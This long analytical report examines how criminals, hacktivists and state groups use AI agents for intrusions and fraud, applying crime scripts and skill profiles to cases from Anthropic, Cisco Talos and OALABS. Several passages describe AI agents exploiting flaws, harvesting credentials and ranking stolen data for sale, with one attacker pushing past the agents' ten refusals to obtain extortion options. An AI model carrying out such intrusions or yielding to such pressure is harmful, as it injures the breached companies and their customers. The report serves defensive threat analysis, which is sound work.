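# How offenders' skill with AI tools matures, and how long defenders' advantages last

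## The question, the people involved and the basic terms

Criminals, political activists and state intelligence services use artificial intelligence to break into computer networks, defraud people and spread propaganda. Some occasionally ask a chatbot for help. Others hand whole tasks to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. Their skill varies widely. A few run campaigns against dozens of organisations at once, while others cannot get their own software to work and leave behind files that let investigators retrace much of what they did.

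Some defences work only because offenders are clumsy with AI agents, and an offender who is clumsy today may be competent next year. Other defences work whatever the attacker's skill. Once a company has patched a flaw, neither an amateur nor a spy can exploit it. But a company that takes a month to patch is safe only from attackers who need longer than a month to exploit the flaw. Defenders need to know which protections depend on offenders' present lack of skill, and how long each of those will last.

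In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency's staff also found that the attackers' AI tools make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can detect them easily. They warned that defenders may lose this advantage if future tools put stealth first, but gave no date for when that might happen.

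### The operators

An operator is the person who directs an AI tool in an offence. Operators' goals are mostly the same as they were before AI. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The gain that matters most depends on the operator.

A novice wants to do something they could not do at all before. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes a novice with little grasp of programming who had a model write software for flooding targets with junk traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The model built the basic tool and then began to object. The operator could not develop it further alone, and spent much of the surviving record arguing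 with the model.

A fraudster needs a believable story more than a way into a computer. Fluent messages, convincing fake websites and cloned voices help, and *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes suspected cases in which victims thought they heard a relative in distress. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, found that AI had changed this sort of work most, while beginners at hacking still did better with ready-made scripts than with AI.

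Skilled criminals already know how to break in, and they want to handle more victims, faster, with fewer people. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion, the suspected affiliates went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

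Hacktivists attack for a political cause, usually without staff or a budget, to expose or embarrass an opponent. Anthropic's investigators followed one French speaker who got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets and built a search engine for looking up a movement's supporters by name. State groups want intelligence, and want to keep their access for a long time without anyone noticing. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products had recognised its malicious software, and to rebuild it when they had.

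These kinds overlap. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation in the same report were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. Some analysts therefore grade operations by capacity rather than motive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 scale by Nevo and colleagues that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities).

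Researchers disagree about how much AI narrows the skill gaps on such a scale. Anthropic's investigators hold that intent now separates criminal groups from state groups better than sophistication does. The Talos analysts came to nearly the opposite view, that a person's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, while Talos could study only people who had left their files exposed, which probably skews its sample towards careless people. Both findings could be true if AI raises everyone's output but skilled people stay ahead. Forecasters can safely conclude only that a polished attack no longer proves a state was behind it, and that access to a strong model does not make a novice the equal of a professional.

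### Asking for help and delegating a task

Someone who asks a chatbot for help still carries out the operation themselves. They ask a question, get text or code back, run it, read the error message and decide what to try next. Hughes and colleagues compare this with the cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites that programmers used before chatbots. Even if the answer is excellent, every step needs a person who understands roughly what to do with it.

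An agent removes most of that waiting. Developers train the model to produce structured requests, such as "read this file" or "write this file", alongside ordinary text. Software around the model, called the agent framework, carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. This repeats until the job is finished or the operator stops it. The framework also gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions. Memory lets a campaign resume after a break with its target list and notes intact. Some frameworks also have a lead agent that divides the work among other agents running in parallel.

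A forecast has to follow models and frameworks separately, because an offender can gain a good deal by putting the same model into a better framework. Several frameworks, including PentAGI and Artex, are free to download. The NCSC describes this class of software as made for red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission to find its weak points. An operator who uses one of these frameworks gets much of the engineering that would otherwise take a team.

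An operator who delegates work to an AI must be able to state a goal and tell whether it has been reached, but need not understand the steps in between, at least while everything works. Vibe coding, which means making software by describing the wanted result to an AI and reading little or none of the code, is an everyday example. One of the operators whose records Talos recovered, a bulk mailer, sometimes gave instructions as short as "u do it". The mailing platform later broke in ways the operator could see but not fix, and much of the record consists of the AI repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

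In the most advanced uses, AI agents operate for a time without human direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a general shift from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such framework attacked flaws for which patches already existed, without human input. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours.

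Such cases are still a minority of reported attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. Its compilers warn that they count published reports, and autonomous attacks are more newsworthy than those in which someone asked for help with a script, so the true share of autonomous attacks may well be lower. Autonomy is also a poor measure of harm. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned access into money, and that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

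### Uplift, skill and windows

Uplift is how much more an offender achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. For example, a thief who needs a week to search one victim's files without AI, but only an afternoon with it, has gained uplift in speed. Murray and colleagues instead divide uplift by its effect on attacks: efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims.

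All these definitions require a comparison that is hard to make outside a controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another and compare what the groups can do, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Investigators of real crimes have no second group, so when they report uplift, they are estimating what the same person would have managed without AI. Careful investigators can reach very different estimates.

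A skill profile is an offender's separate levels of ability in each step of an offence, rather than one overall grade. The standard example is the bulk mailer, whom Talos rated intermediate to advanced at running mail campaigns and novice to intermediate at writing software. An average would mislead because one weak step can sharply reduce the chance that the whole offence succeeds. Suppose an offence has five independent steps and the offender succeeds at each nine times in ten. The offence then succeeds about 59% of the time. If the success rate for one step falls to two in ten, the figure falls to 13%, even though the other four skills are unchanged. AI help with that step would benefit this offender more than help with the other four together.

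Operational security is the care an offender takes not to reveal their identity, tools or plans. It can lag far behind technical ability. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials, but exposed the address of their own server and the access tokens of several of their own messaging bots. AI tools create a new risk of exposure because many keep a session log, a record of the operator's instructions and the tool's actions. The Talos study analysed such logs.

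Offenders can also buy skills they lack. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to people without the skill to supply their own. For example, someone who cannot build a network of hijacked computers can rent one by the hour. According to Hughes and colleagues, the trade arose because early criminal tools were hard to use. Buyers paid for help setting them up, and sellers found that they earned more by providing the tool and the help together as a service. A profile based only on what a person can do unaided will therefore underestimate anyone who can pay for help.

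A defender window is a period when defenders have an advantage that offenders have not yet removed. Today's agent frameworks are noisy, which gives defenders one such window. It lasts until somebody builds a quiet framework and enough offenders switch to it. Crime-as-a-service tends to shorten the delay between those two events, because one competent developer can improve many customers' tools at once.

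### Capability, attempted use and successful use

People who argue about AI and crime often misunderstand each other because some are talking about what a model can do in a test, some about what offenders try, and others about what succeeds often enough to matter. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

AI models perform very well in hacking tests and are still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest hacking range built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a practice environment with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC responded on 1 December 2026 by telling organisations to reassess their risk. Earlier that year, Hughes and colleagues had argued that laboratory results are a poor guide to crime, because experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that forum users cannot, and because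 an old script that works may be cheaper than an unproven technology. Free frameworks have since weakened the point about equipment, but the point about cost and habit still stands, because a criminal with a working business has little reason to rebuild it.

Attempted use is easier to count. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This count includes only people whom one company caught, so it leaves out those it missed and everyone who used an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's oversight. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, now assumes that all threat actors use AI in some capacity. If he is right, knowing that an offender uses AI hardly helps a forecaster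 any more, who instead needs to know which steps the offender uses it for and how well it works for them.

Many attempts fail. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every route to the model failed. Other operations have little effect even when the AI produces what was asked for. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but hardly anyone seems to have engaged with them.

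Murray and colleagues offer a way to hold all this together. They estimate expected yearly damage from four quantities, which in simplified form multiply:

expected damage = number of offenders × attempts per offender per year × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, if 500 offenders each make 20 attempts a year and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there are 10 successes. If agents then triple the number of attempts but make so much noise that only one in 3,000 succeeds, there are still 10 successes. If a quieter framework restores the old success rate, the number rises to 30, though the models may not have improved at all. From outside, the end of a defender window can look like this sudden rise. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact estimates yet, and the formula is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for deciding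 who is right.

British reports from autumn 2026 show why claims about success need careful reading. In September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. These statements can all be true, since AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total stays level if attackers are only changing tools. The total may also have begun to climb before the figures showed it. Public counts cannot be used to tell which explanation is right because, as Maras points out, countries share neither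 definitions of AI crime nor a standard way of recording it.

### The order of work

A forecaster who wants to say how long a defence will last can start by writing a crime script, which sets out the steps of the offence in order, with the needs and weak points of each. The next task is to build a skill profile by judging the offender's ability at each step. The forecaster then looks at the rate of adoption, which means how quickly offenders took up earlier technologies and how quickly they are taking up this one. Adoption depends on learning, so the forecaster also has to trace how know-how passes from the few who have it to the many who would pay for it, and what careless operators reveal in the meantime. The forecaster can then estimate the window for each of the defenders' advantages, meaning how long it will last. The finished forecast includes a probability and a date so that somebody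 can later check it.

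## Writing out an offence step by step

Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, proposed crime scripts in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He was writing for people who try to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens, such as by fitting a barrier to a car park, rather than by changing offenders. They need to know how offenders commit a particular crime, but for many crimes they had only fragmentary information.

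Cornish took the idea of a script from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested in 1977 that people remember everyday routines as scripts. Someone who knows the restaurant script expects to wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish argued that practised offenders also have routines, which an analyst can write down.

The analyst divides the offence into scenes and records the actions, people (including the victim), equipment and place in each. Cornish also offered a standard sequence to fill in: preparation, entry to the setting, the conditions the offender waits for or creates, the main action, the aftermath and the exit. Trying to fill in every stage shows the analyst what is missing, often the preparation or the aftermath.

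He advised starting from a single incident and grouping it with others like it. "Theft" and even "robbery" are too broad, because subway muggers and gangs that rob banks need different things and fail for different reasons. By the same reasoning, "AI-enabled fraud" is too broad for a script, while "a false payment request from a club's chair to its treasurer" is about right.

Once the steps are written out, the analyst can ask what would stop, slow or expose the offender at each one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing has done this for one of Cornish's car-theft scripts. It matches alarms and immobilisers to the theft itself, attendants or barriers to driving out of the car park, and vehicle tracking and surveillance of dumping sites to the aftermath.

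Defenders seldom have the money to act against every step of an offence. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, suggest choosing a step that the offender can complete in only one way, or one that is critical to the crime. They reviewed 19 studies and found three elements that recur across types of online fraud: contact with the victim, helpers from outside the core group, and money mules, whose bank accounts carry the money from victim to offender. Without mules, the money would have to go straight to the offenders, and a bank or the police could easily identify them. Mules are therefore an attractive target for intervention, but very few of the studies examined measures against the crimes they described.

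The method is also less standardised than it appears. Analysts can work from interviews with offenders, which Leclerc and Morgenthaler consider the ideal source, or from court papers, police reports, victims' statements and forums. Dehghanniri and Borrion, of University College London, found no publication that described the whole process of writing a script. Two competent analysts may therefore divide the same offence into different steps, and there is no agreed standard for choosing between their versions.

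### Scripts and the ATT&CK catalogue

Security teams have their own ways of describing attacks. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps in a fixed order. ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures without tying them to one sequence. A related model, Attack Flow, joins these entries into diagrams with branches and loops.

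In August 2026 Cisco Talos compared crime scripts with the Kill Chain, ATT&CK and Attack Flow. Its analysts consider the Kill Chain too rigid for many attacks, and Attack Flow diagrams thorough but daunting for people without technical training. They liken ATT&CK's techniques to building blocks, an Attack Flow diagram to the engineer's blueprint, and a crime script to an artist's impression of the finished building.

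The comparison understates the value of scripts, which can also cover places and people outside the victim's network, such as a mule or a bank clerk. ATT&CK is better for configuring a detection system, because a security team can look for traces of a particular technique. A script is more useful for working out where an offender is short of time, skill or trustworthy helpers, which a forecaster needs to know before judging what AI will change. An analyst can use both by writing the script first and then attaching ATT&CK techniques to the steps that happen on a computer.

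### A script for email fraud

The Talos analysts demonstrated the method on business email compromise, in which someone with authority to pay receives an urgent request that seems to come from a superior. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists losses of $3 billion from this fraud in 2025, second only to investment fraud. The Talos script describes an imagined general case rather than particular crimes.

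In steps 1 to 4, the offender finds an organisation, learns who can make payments and whom that person obeys, and settles on a pretext. This research took so long by hand that offenders mostly aimed at larger businesses. AI can automate it across many organisations. Talos suggests creating fictitious organisations with public profiles purely as decoys, so that a message to one exposes its sender. AI companies may also notice repeated research of this kind, although it is hard to tell from ordinary business enquiries. They will see nothing if the offender runs an open-weight model.

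**Step 5: the message.** The offender can use AI to fit the request to the organisation's projects, vocabulary and tone. AI companies are again the ones who could interrupt this step, by looking for accounts that produce such messages in bulk.

**Step 6: delivery.** Talos rates this as the most effective place to intervene. However good the messages are, they must be sent from an account, and email providers can slow or block one that suddenly behaves oddly or sends in high volume. This works less well when the offender has taken over the superior's real account and needs to send only one or two messages.

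**Step 7: the victim's decision.** AI helps the offender here mainly through the earlier steps, because a well-researched message gives the victim less reason for suspicion. The victim's organisation can insist on verified purchase orders and delay payments. In April 2026 Cisco Talos described an attempt on a small community association whose treasurer received a request with the right names and an ordinary sum. The reason seemed vague and the tone slightly off, so the treasurer telephoned the chair, who knew nothing about it. That defence depended on the treasurer noticing the tone, which will become less reliable as models improve. A rule that somebody must always call a known number before paying a new account would require a call even if the message sounded right.

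**Moving the money.** Talos's list of interventions ends with the victim, but the offender still has to move the money, usually through mules or hijacked personal accounts and a rapid series of transfers. Talos describes no use of AI at this stage. Banks can hold suspicious payments, and police can pursue the people who recruit mules.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested how much models help with a similar sequence. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, used six stages: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion and scaling. They asked fourteen models questions from each stage in three scenarios, one of which involved impersonating a chief executive. In 88.5% of cases the model refused, did not respond or gave only generic material. This is weaker evidence against Talos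 than it first appears, because the models dated from 2025 or earlier and the researchers measured written advice to a person, whereas Talos is concerned with software that does the research itself. The institute's stages also leave out laundering the money.

### When a small victim becomes worth the trouble

Talos's argument about small victims is an economic one, and a simple formula expresses it:

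expected gain per target = chance of success × sum taken − cost of preparation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one fraud attempt in 200 succeeds and each success brings in $5,000. The expected takings are then $25 per target. If research and writing take $60 worth of the offender's time, each attempt loses $35 on average, so a sensible fraudster wouldn't pursue these targets. If AI cuts that cost to $2, each attempt makes $23 on average, even if the messages are no more convincing.

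On the same numbers, a fraudster who spends $60 on preparation needs victims who will lose at least $12,000 when the fraud works, just to break even. If preparation costs $2, the threshold drops to $400, which makes clubs, charities and village shops viable targets.

Training victims also deters less than it used to. If training halves the chance of success to 0.25%, it prevents half the losses, but the expected takings are still $12.50 per attempt. That is well above the $2 an attempt costs, so the fraudster carries on. To make attempts unprofitable, defenders would have to push the success rate below 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

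It is uncertain how well this describes real fraud. Talos treats the attempted fraud against the community association as a sign that the economics have changed, but it is only one incident, and Talos offers no direct evidence that the fraudster used AI. The formula also omits the risk of arrest and the cost of turning a payment into money the offender can spend.

### From stolen credentials to extortion

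The case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates gives a fuller picture because Anthropic could observe AI being used in real intrusions. Its investigators described one eight-stage lifecycle for several clusters of affiliates, which used different tools but had similar aims. Anthropic does not assign a defender to each stage, but most stages have an obvious candidate.

| Stage | What the affiliates did | Who could interrupt |
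|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Gathered stolen credentials, scanned for weak systems, tricked employees by phone and email | Employers, through checks on unexpected callers |
| Discovery | Searched apps, code and storage in bulk for access keys left exposed | Developers and the sites that host their code |
| Validation | Tested the finds and graded them for resale | The services that issued the keys |
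| Expansion | Used one working credential to obtain more access inside the victim | The victim's security team |
| Exfiltration | Moved data out through six kinds of channel, including consumer cloud storage | The victim and the storage providers |
| Warehousing | Kept the stolen data in order, for reuse and sale | Hosting companies and police |
| Persistence | Created new credentials that would survive a reset of the old ones | The victim, by auditing new accounts and keys |
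| Monetisation | Sold data and access, stole money directly, threatened to publish | Banks, police and victims who refuse to pay |

Victims overlapped across intrusions because expanding inside one victim gave the affiliates credentials for another. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Affiliates sometimes also stole keys to AI services and used those services to run further attacks.

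The attackers made money in several ways. Affiliates put more than a terabyte of one technology provider's data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Anthropic's timings cover getting in and taking data, but not how long the affiliates took to get paid, and total output depends on that as much as on the speed of the intrusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lone fraudster works 200 hours a month, and each successful theft takes 2 hours of preparation and 18 hours of cashing out. That allows 10 thefts a month. If AI makes preparation ten times faster but leaves cashing out unchanged, each theft takes 18.2 hours, and the monthly total rises to about 11.

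If the hours were reversed, with 18 for preparation and 2 for cashing out, the same AI would raise the total from 10 to about 53. A forecaster who knows only that AI made preparation ten times faster cannot tell these two cases apart. The limit is stricter if separate people do the two jobs, because a group whose mules can handle ten payments a month can complete only ten thefts a month, however many victims it deceives.

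Evidence from a criminal forum fits the idea that AI has reached the early steps first. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. AI terms appeared in 1.04% of posts and comments in the hacking community, 0.05% of those about carrying out bank fraud, and 0.04% of those about laundering. The laundering community's small size does not explain the gap, because at the hacking community's rate it would have produced about 117 mentions of AI, and the researchers found five. The first came 27 months after the release of ChatGPT. Laundering posts also drew more replies than those about any other stage, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work.

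None of this proves that cashing out is the bottleneck. People mention AI most where they discuss software, and someone who uses a chatbot to recruit mules may not mention it. The attempt on the community association is slight evidence against a bottleneck. A fraudster who can cash out only a few payments a month should save that capacity for large victims, so either this one had capacity to spare or small payments are easier to move.

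### How scripts mislead

Researchers rebuild scripts from cases that came to light. A detailed ransomware script in Leclerc and Morgenthaler's review, for example, came from Dutch court documents and interviews with experts, so it is probably more accurate for gangs the police caught than for those they did not. Anthropic's investigators, by contrast, see most clearly the parts of an offence that pass through Claude. Scripts also go out of date. In 2023 Leclerc and Morgenthaler knew of no script research on laundering through cryptocurrency or gift cards, though both were already common. Analysts may therefore know least about the step on which the bottleneck calculation depends. Leclerc and Morgenthaler recommend rebuilding each script from different sets of data and updating it regularly.

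A numbered list also makes an offence look more orderly than it is. Cornish warned that offenders may reorder scenes, shorten them, skip them or carry them out in parallel. Anthropic's diagram places persistence after the theft of data, but an intruder has good reason to secure lasting access earlier. Adding up the time each step takes can therefore overestimate how long defenders have to respond. An offender whose agents run three two-hour steps at once may need only two hours, not six.

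The word "offender" can mislead in the same way. Of the 50,761 accounts that Sundriyal and colleagues studied, 71.6% posted about a single stage, and only 89 were active in all three later stages (forging identities, executing the fraud and laundering) and at least one earlier stage. Many of the rest may be onlookers, but a script that reads like one person's work may still describe several strangers who buy from one another. If one of them is removed, someone else can take their place.

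The most serious problem for a forecast is substitution. Cornish illustrated it with "ringing", in which thieves steal a car, hide it, disguise it, market it and sell it on. If each of these five scenes has two variants, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes through the crime. Blocking one variant of one scene still leaves 16 routes, but blocking both variants of that scene leaves none. Real scenes usually have more variants, though not every combination works. Phishing gangs in the Netherlands, for instance, either withdrew cash with victims' bank cards or sent the money to mules' accounts, so a bank that stopped only the transfers would still have faced the card withdrawals.

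Offenders also invent variants that nobody has recorded. Cornish expected scripts to grow mainly as offenders overcame the obstacles put in their way. He repeats an example from subway stations, where posters warned passengers about pickpockets. Passengers who read the posters checked their wallets, and thieves who were watching learned which pocket to pick.

In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) argued that the cognitive theory Cornish borrowed was rather unclear and too narrow to support current research. In practice, a script may describe what offenders did in past cases or everything they could do, and analysts do not always say which. Past behaviour is easier to document, but a forecaster needs to know what else the offender could do if a step is blocked.

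AI agents probably widen those options, at least for steps that happen on a computer. They cannot so easily supply more willing mules. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates often gave an agent only a general goal. The alternatives then come from the model rather than the offender's experience, so a script based on the offender's habits will miss some of them.

A script meant for forecasting should therefore list, for each step, every known way of completing it, who or what makes the decisions, how long the step takes, and the date and source of the evidence. Cornish also recommended collecting failed and abandoned attempts, which most case files cover poorly. These attempts are often the best evidence of where offenders get stuck, and so of where AI would help them most.

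## Judging what an offender can and cannot do with AI

Once the script is written, the analyst has to judge how well a particular operator manages each step. Tool quality was once a fair clue, because someone whose malware worked well could probably write it or pay somebody who could. That clue is weaker now that a model can write tidy code for a person who can't read it.

An analyst learns more from what happens when something breaks. Four grades cover most cases. An *independent* operator can fix the fault alone. A *directing* operator can diagnose it and guide the AI to a fix. A *dependent* operator knows at most that something is wrong and has to leave the rest to the AI. A *blocked* operator fails at the step even with the AI's help.

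The grades matter to a forecast because the next model will not help all operators equally. It should help dependent operators most, since the AI's faults are what hold them back, while independent operators mainly save time. Dependent operators also lose most if an AI company bans their account.

### Five operators, step by step

The session logs that Cisco Talos analysed in August 2026 are detailed enough to grade in this way. Talos itself mostly gives each person two ratings, one for running operations and one for writing software.

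The bulk mailer was sending real messages to old addresses to find out which still accepted mail. This person understood how email providers judge senders and how much mail they will accept. When the AI-built system reported that it had delivered all 2,050 messages it sent, the mailer saw that this was implausible, where a novice might have believed it. But the digital signature that shows a message comes from its stated domain failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit the mail.

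Another operator, probably a French speaker, exploited React2Shell, a publicly known flaw in software that many websites run on. The operator used AI to expand published research and demonstration code into a system that scanned websites and collected passwords and access keys from the vulnerable ones. The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files contain data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Many of the listed sites may never have been vulnerable, so this rate is a poor measure of skill. The code is better evidence, and it mislabelled flaws, repeated itself and included features that did not work as described. Talos recovered no conversations in this case, so it is hard to know how the operator dealt with faults.

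The cryptocurrency miner, a Turkish speaker, got into file-sharing programs that still had default or weak passwords and used their owners' computers to mine a currency called Monero. The recovered inventory lists 814 accessible copies of one program, and the miner got into 68 of more than 8,800 copies of another. At most 582 machines were mining at once, and payments reached the miner's wallet. This is the only one of the five cases in which Talos confirmed any income, but it is weak evidence of uplift because the conversations show AI repairing the miner's servers and none directly connects AI to the mining software. The miner also wanted several AIs to work in parallel and take orders by phone, but Talos found no sign that this system ever ran.

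The tester, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, may have been doing some legitimate security consulting. Over 64 sessions, the AI ran more than 500 commands, built a password-guessing tool, fixed its memory problems and left it running in the background. The surviving log records about 1.9 million guesses, all wrong. The AI helped the tester carry out a bad plan faster. When the early guesses failed, the tester asked for bigger batches and one more username.

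The novice who owned a botnet of nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions complained that devices were not connecting properly but had little idea why. The table gives a grade for all five, or "not shown" where there is no evidence.

| Operator | Building the tools | Running them | Reaching targets | Making money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mailer | Dependent: message signing stayed broken | Independent: spotted false delivery figures | Not shown: already held the addresses | Not shown: planned to promote a game |
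| React2Shell operator | Directing, with low confidence: working but brittle code | Directing: scanned on a large scale and sorted the results | Directing: data from 54 hosts | Not shown: had built tools for spam and for checking cryptocurrency balances |
| Botnet owner | Dependent: could not extend the basic tool | Dependent: could not explain lost connections | Not shown: already held the televisions | Not shown |
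| Miner | Directing: duplicated scripts, protocol mistakes | Independent: kept hundreds of machines working | Independent: relied on weak passwords | Independent: received payments |
| Tester | Dependent: asked how to run the code | Directing: knew the common testing tools | Blocked: 1.9 million failed guesses | Not shown |

None of the five could build tools independently, but the mailer, the React2Shell operator and the miner all got a real operation running. An analyst who graded only their code would have missed most of the differences between them.

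The table has no column for operational security because everyone in it would be rated equally poor. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that his team found the records after the hackers accidentally exposed them online.

### The attacker who breached 14 companies

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is the fullest public account of a low-skilled attacker who still achieved a lot. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working directory. It held complete installations of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, along with logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The logs contained the attacker's instructions, the agents' actions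 and the models' internal reasoning. Because there were so many sessions, the researchers had Claude write a program to help sort them.

The attacker had stolen the Claude installation too. It had belonged to a software developer who used it on a rented server to design websites. An intruder got into that server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later somebody copied all of it to a machine under the attacker's control. The same history therefore contained both the developer's web projects and the attacker's intrusions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the directory also held other stolen Claude installations, so the attacker probably made a habit of stealing them.

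The attacker contributed little. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* lists targets, goals, credentials and prompts, some as vague as "recon this". Claude identified the services a company had exposed to the internet, looked for publicly known flaws in them, wrote code to exploit those flaws and checked that it had got in. Once inside, it searched for passwords, databases, invoices and anything else of value. Codex had a minor role, which included researching the market where criminals sell access to hacked companies. The logs and other files document breaches of at least 14 companies.

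The attacker had less success turning the breaches into money. Claude wrote a report on each breached company with an estimate of what the stolen data might sell for, and ranked the companies by projected value in a document titled "Goldmine". Most of the agents' ten recorded refusals came at this stage, but the attacker eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and business email compromise. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned any money.

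He also revealed identifying details about himself. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while looking into a suspected break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa. They might never have seen any of it if he had not put his agents, with their full histories, on somebody else's server.

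On the four grades, he was dependent at almost every technical step, but he still got into 14 companies. A forecaster told only that he was "low-skilled" would have expected far fewer victims. Given only the number of victims, the forecaster would have expected an accomplished criminal who got paid.

Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that the agent supplied structure and execution "that the attacker appeared to lack", which is better evidence that he lacked skill than his short prompts are. Experts also give short orders when they trust the tool, and the bulk mailer, who knew a good deal about email, gave equally terse instructions. The attacker used models at least a generation behind the best of their time, so a similar person using newer ones could probably get at least as far.

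### Whether prior skill still matters

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its investigators argue that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate well-funded state operations from individuals. Talos, by contrast, holds that an operator's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Both cite detailed cases.

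Anthropic's most striking example is the French-speaking hacktivist it calls GTG-50029, whose work would have looked like a team's a few years ago. In spring 2026 this person ran the campaign against political and media targets for a month, using stolen keys to AI services. With Claude, they found a way to exploit an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and tested it in a practice environment before using it on at least four victims. They took about 140,000 records, some of them giving people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and copied a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Their search engine for supporters' names combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks.

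It is much less clear that the hacktivist was a novice. Anthropic describes what they did with Claude, but says little about what they could do before. Some of their choices suggest experience. For example, they had several AI models' findings vetted before relying on them, and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring the site would bring the infection back. But the AI might have proposed both ideas. Unless we know who proposed them, the case shows only that one person can now do the work of many, not that an unskilled person can do the work of a skilled one.

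The same problem affects the group Anthropic calls GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that included two undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, took student data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran a research programme in which AI agents examined the software of security products and network devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code in a laboratory. In one month, the programme identified more than a dozen possible flaws in network devices that the makers did not know about.

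The two undergraduates had more training than that word suggests. They were studying computer and communication engineering, which is roughly the right subject, and one had already interned at a security company. They also worked in a team with shared tools and records. They were still young and cheap compared with the staff of an intelligence agency, which is also important.

The OALABS attacker is better evidence for Anthropic's claim than either of Anthropic's own cases, because outsiders could read his prompts and see how little he contributed. But his attacks were not very sophisticated. They relied on publicly known flaws, so a company that patched promptly would have been much safer. Anthropic's investigators write that the attacks in their report were mostly of familiar kinds, but that the economics have changed.

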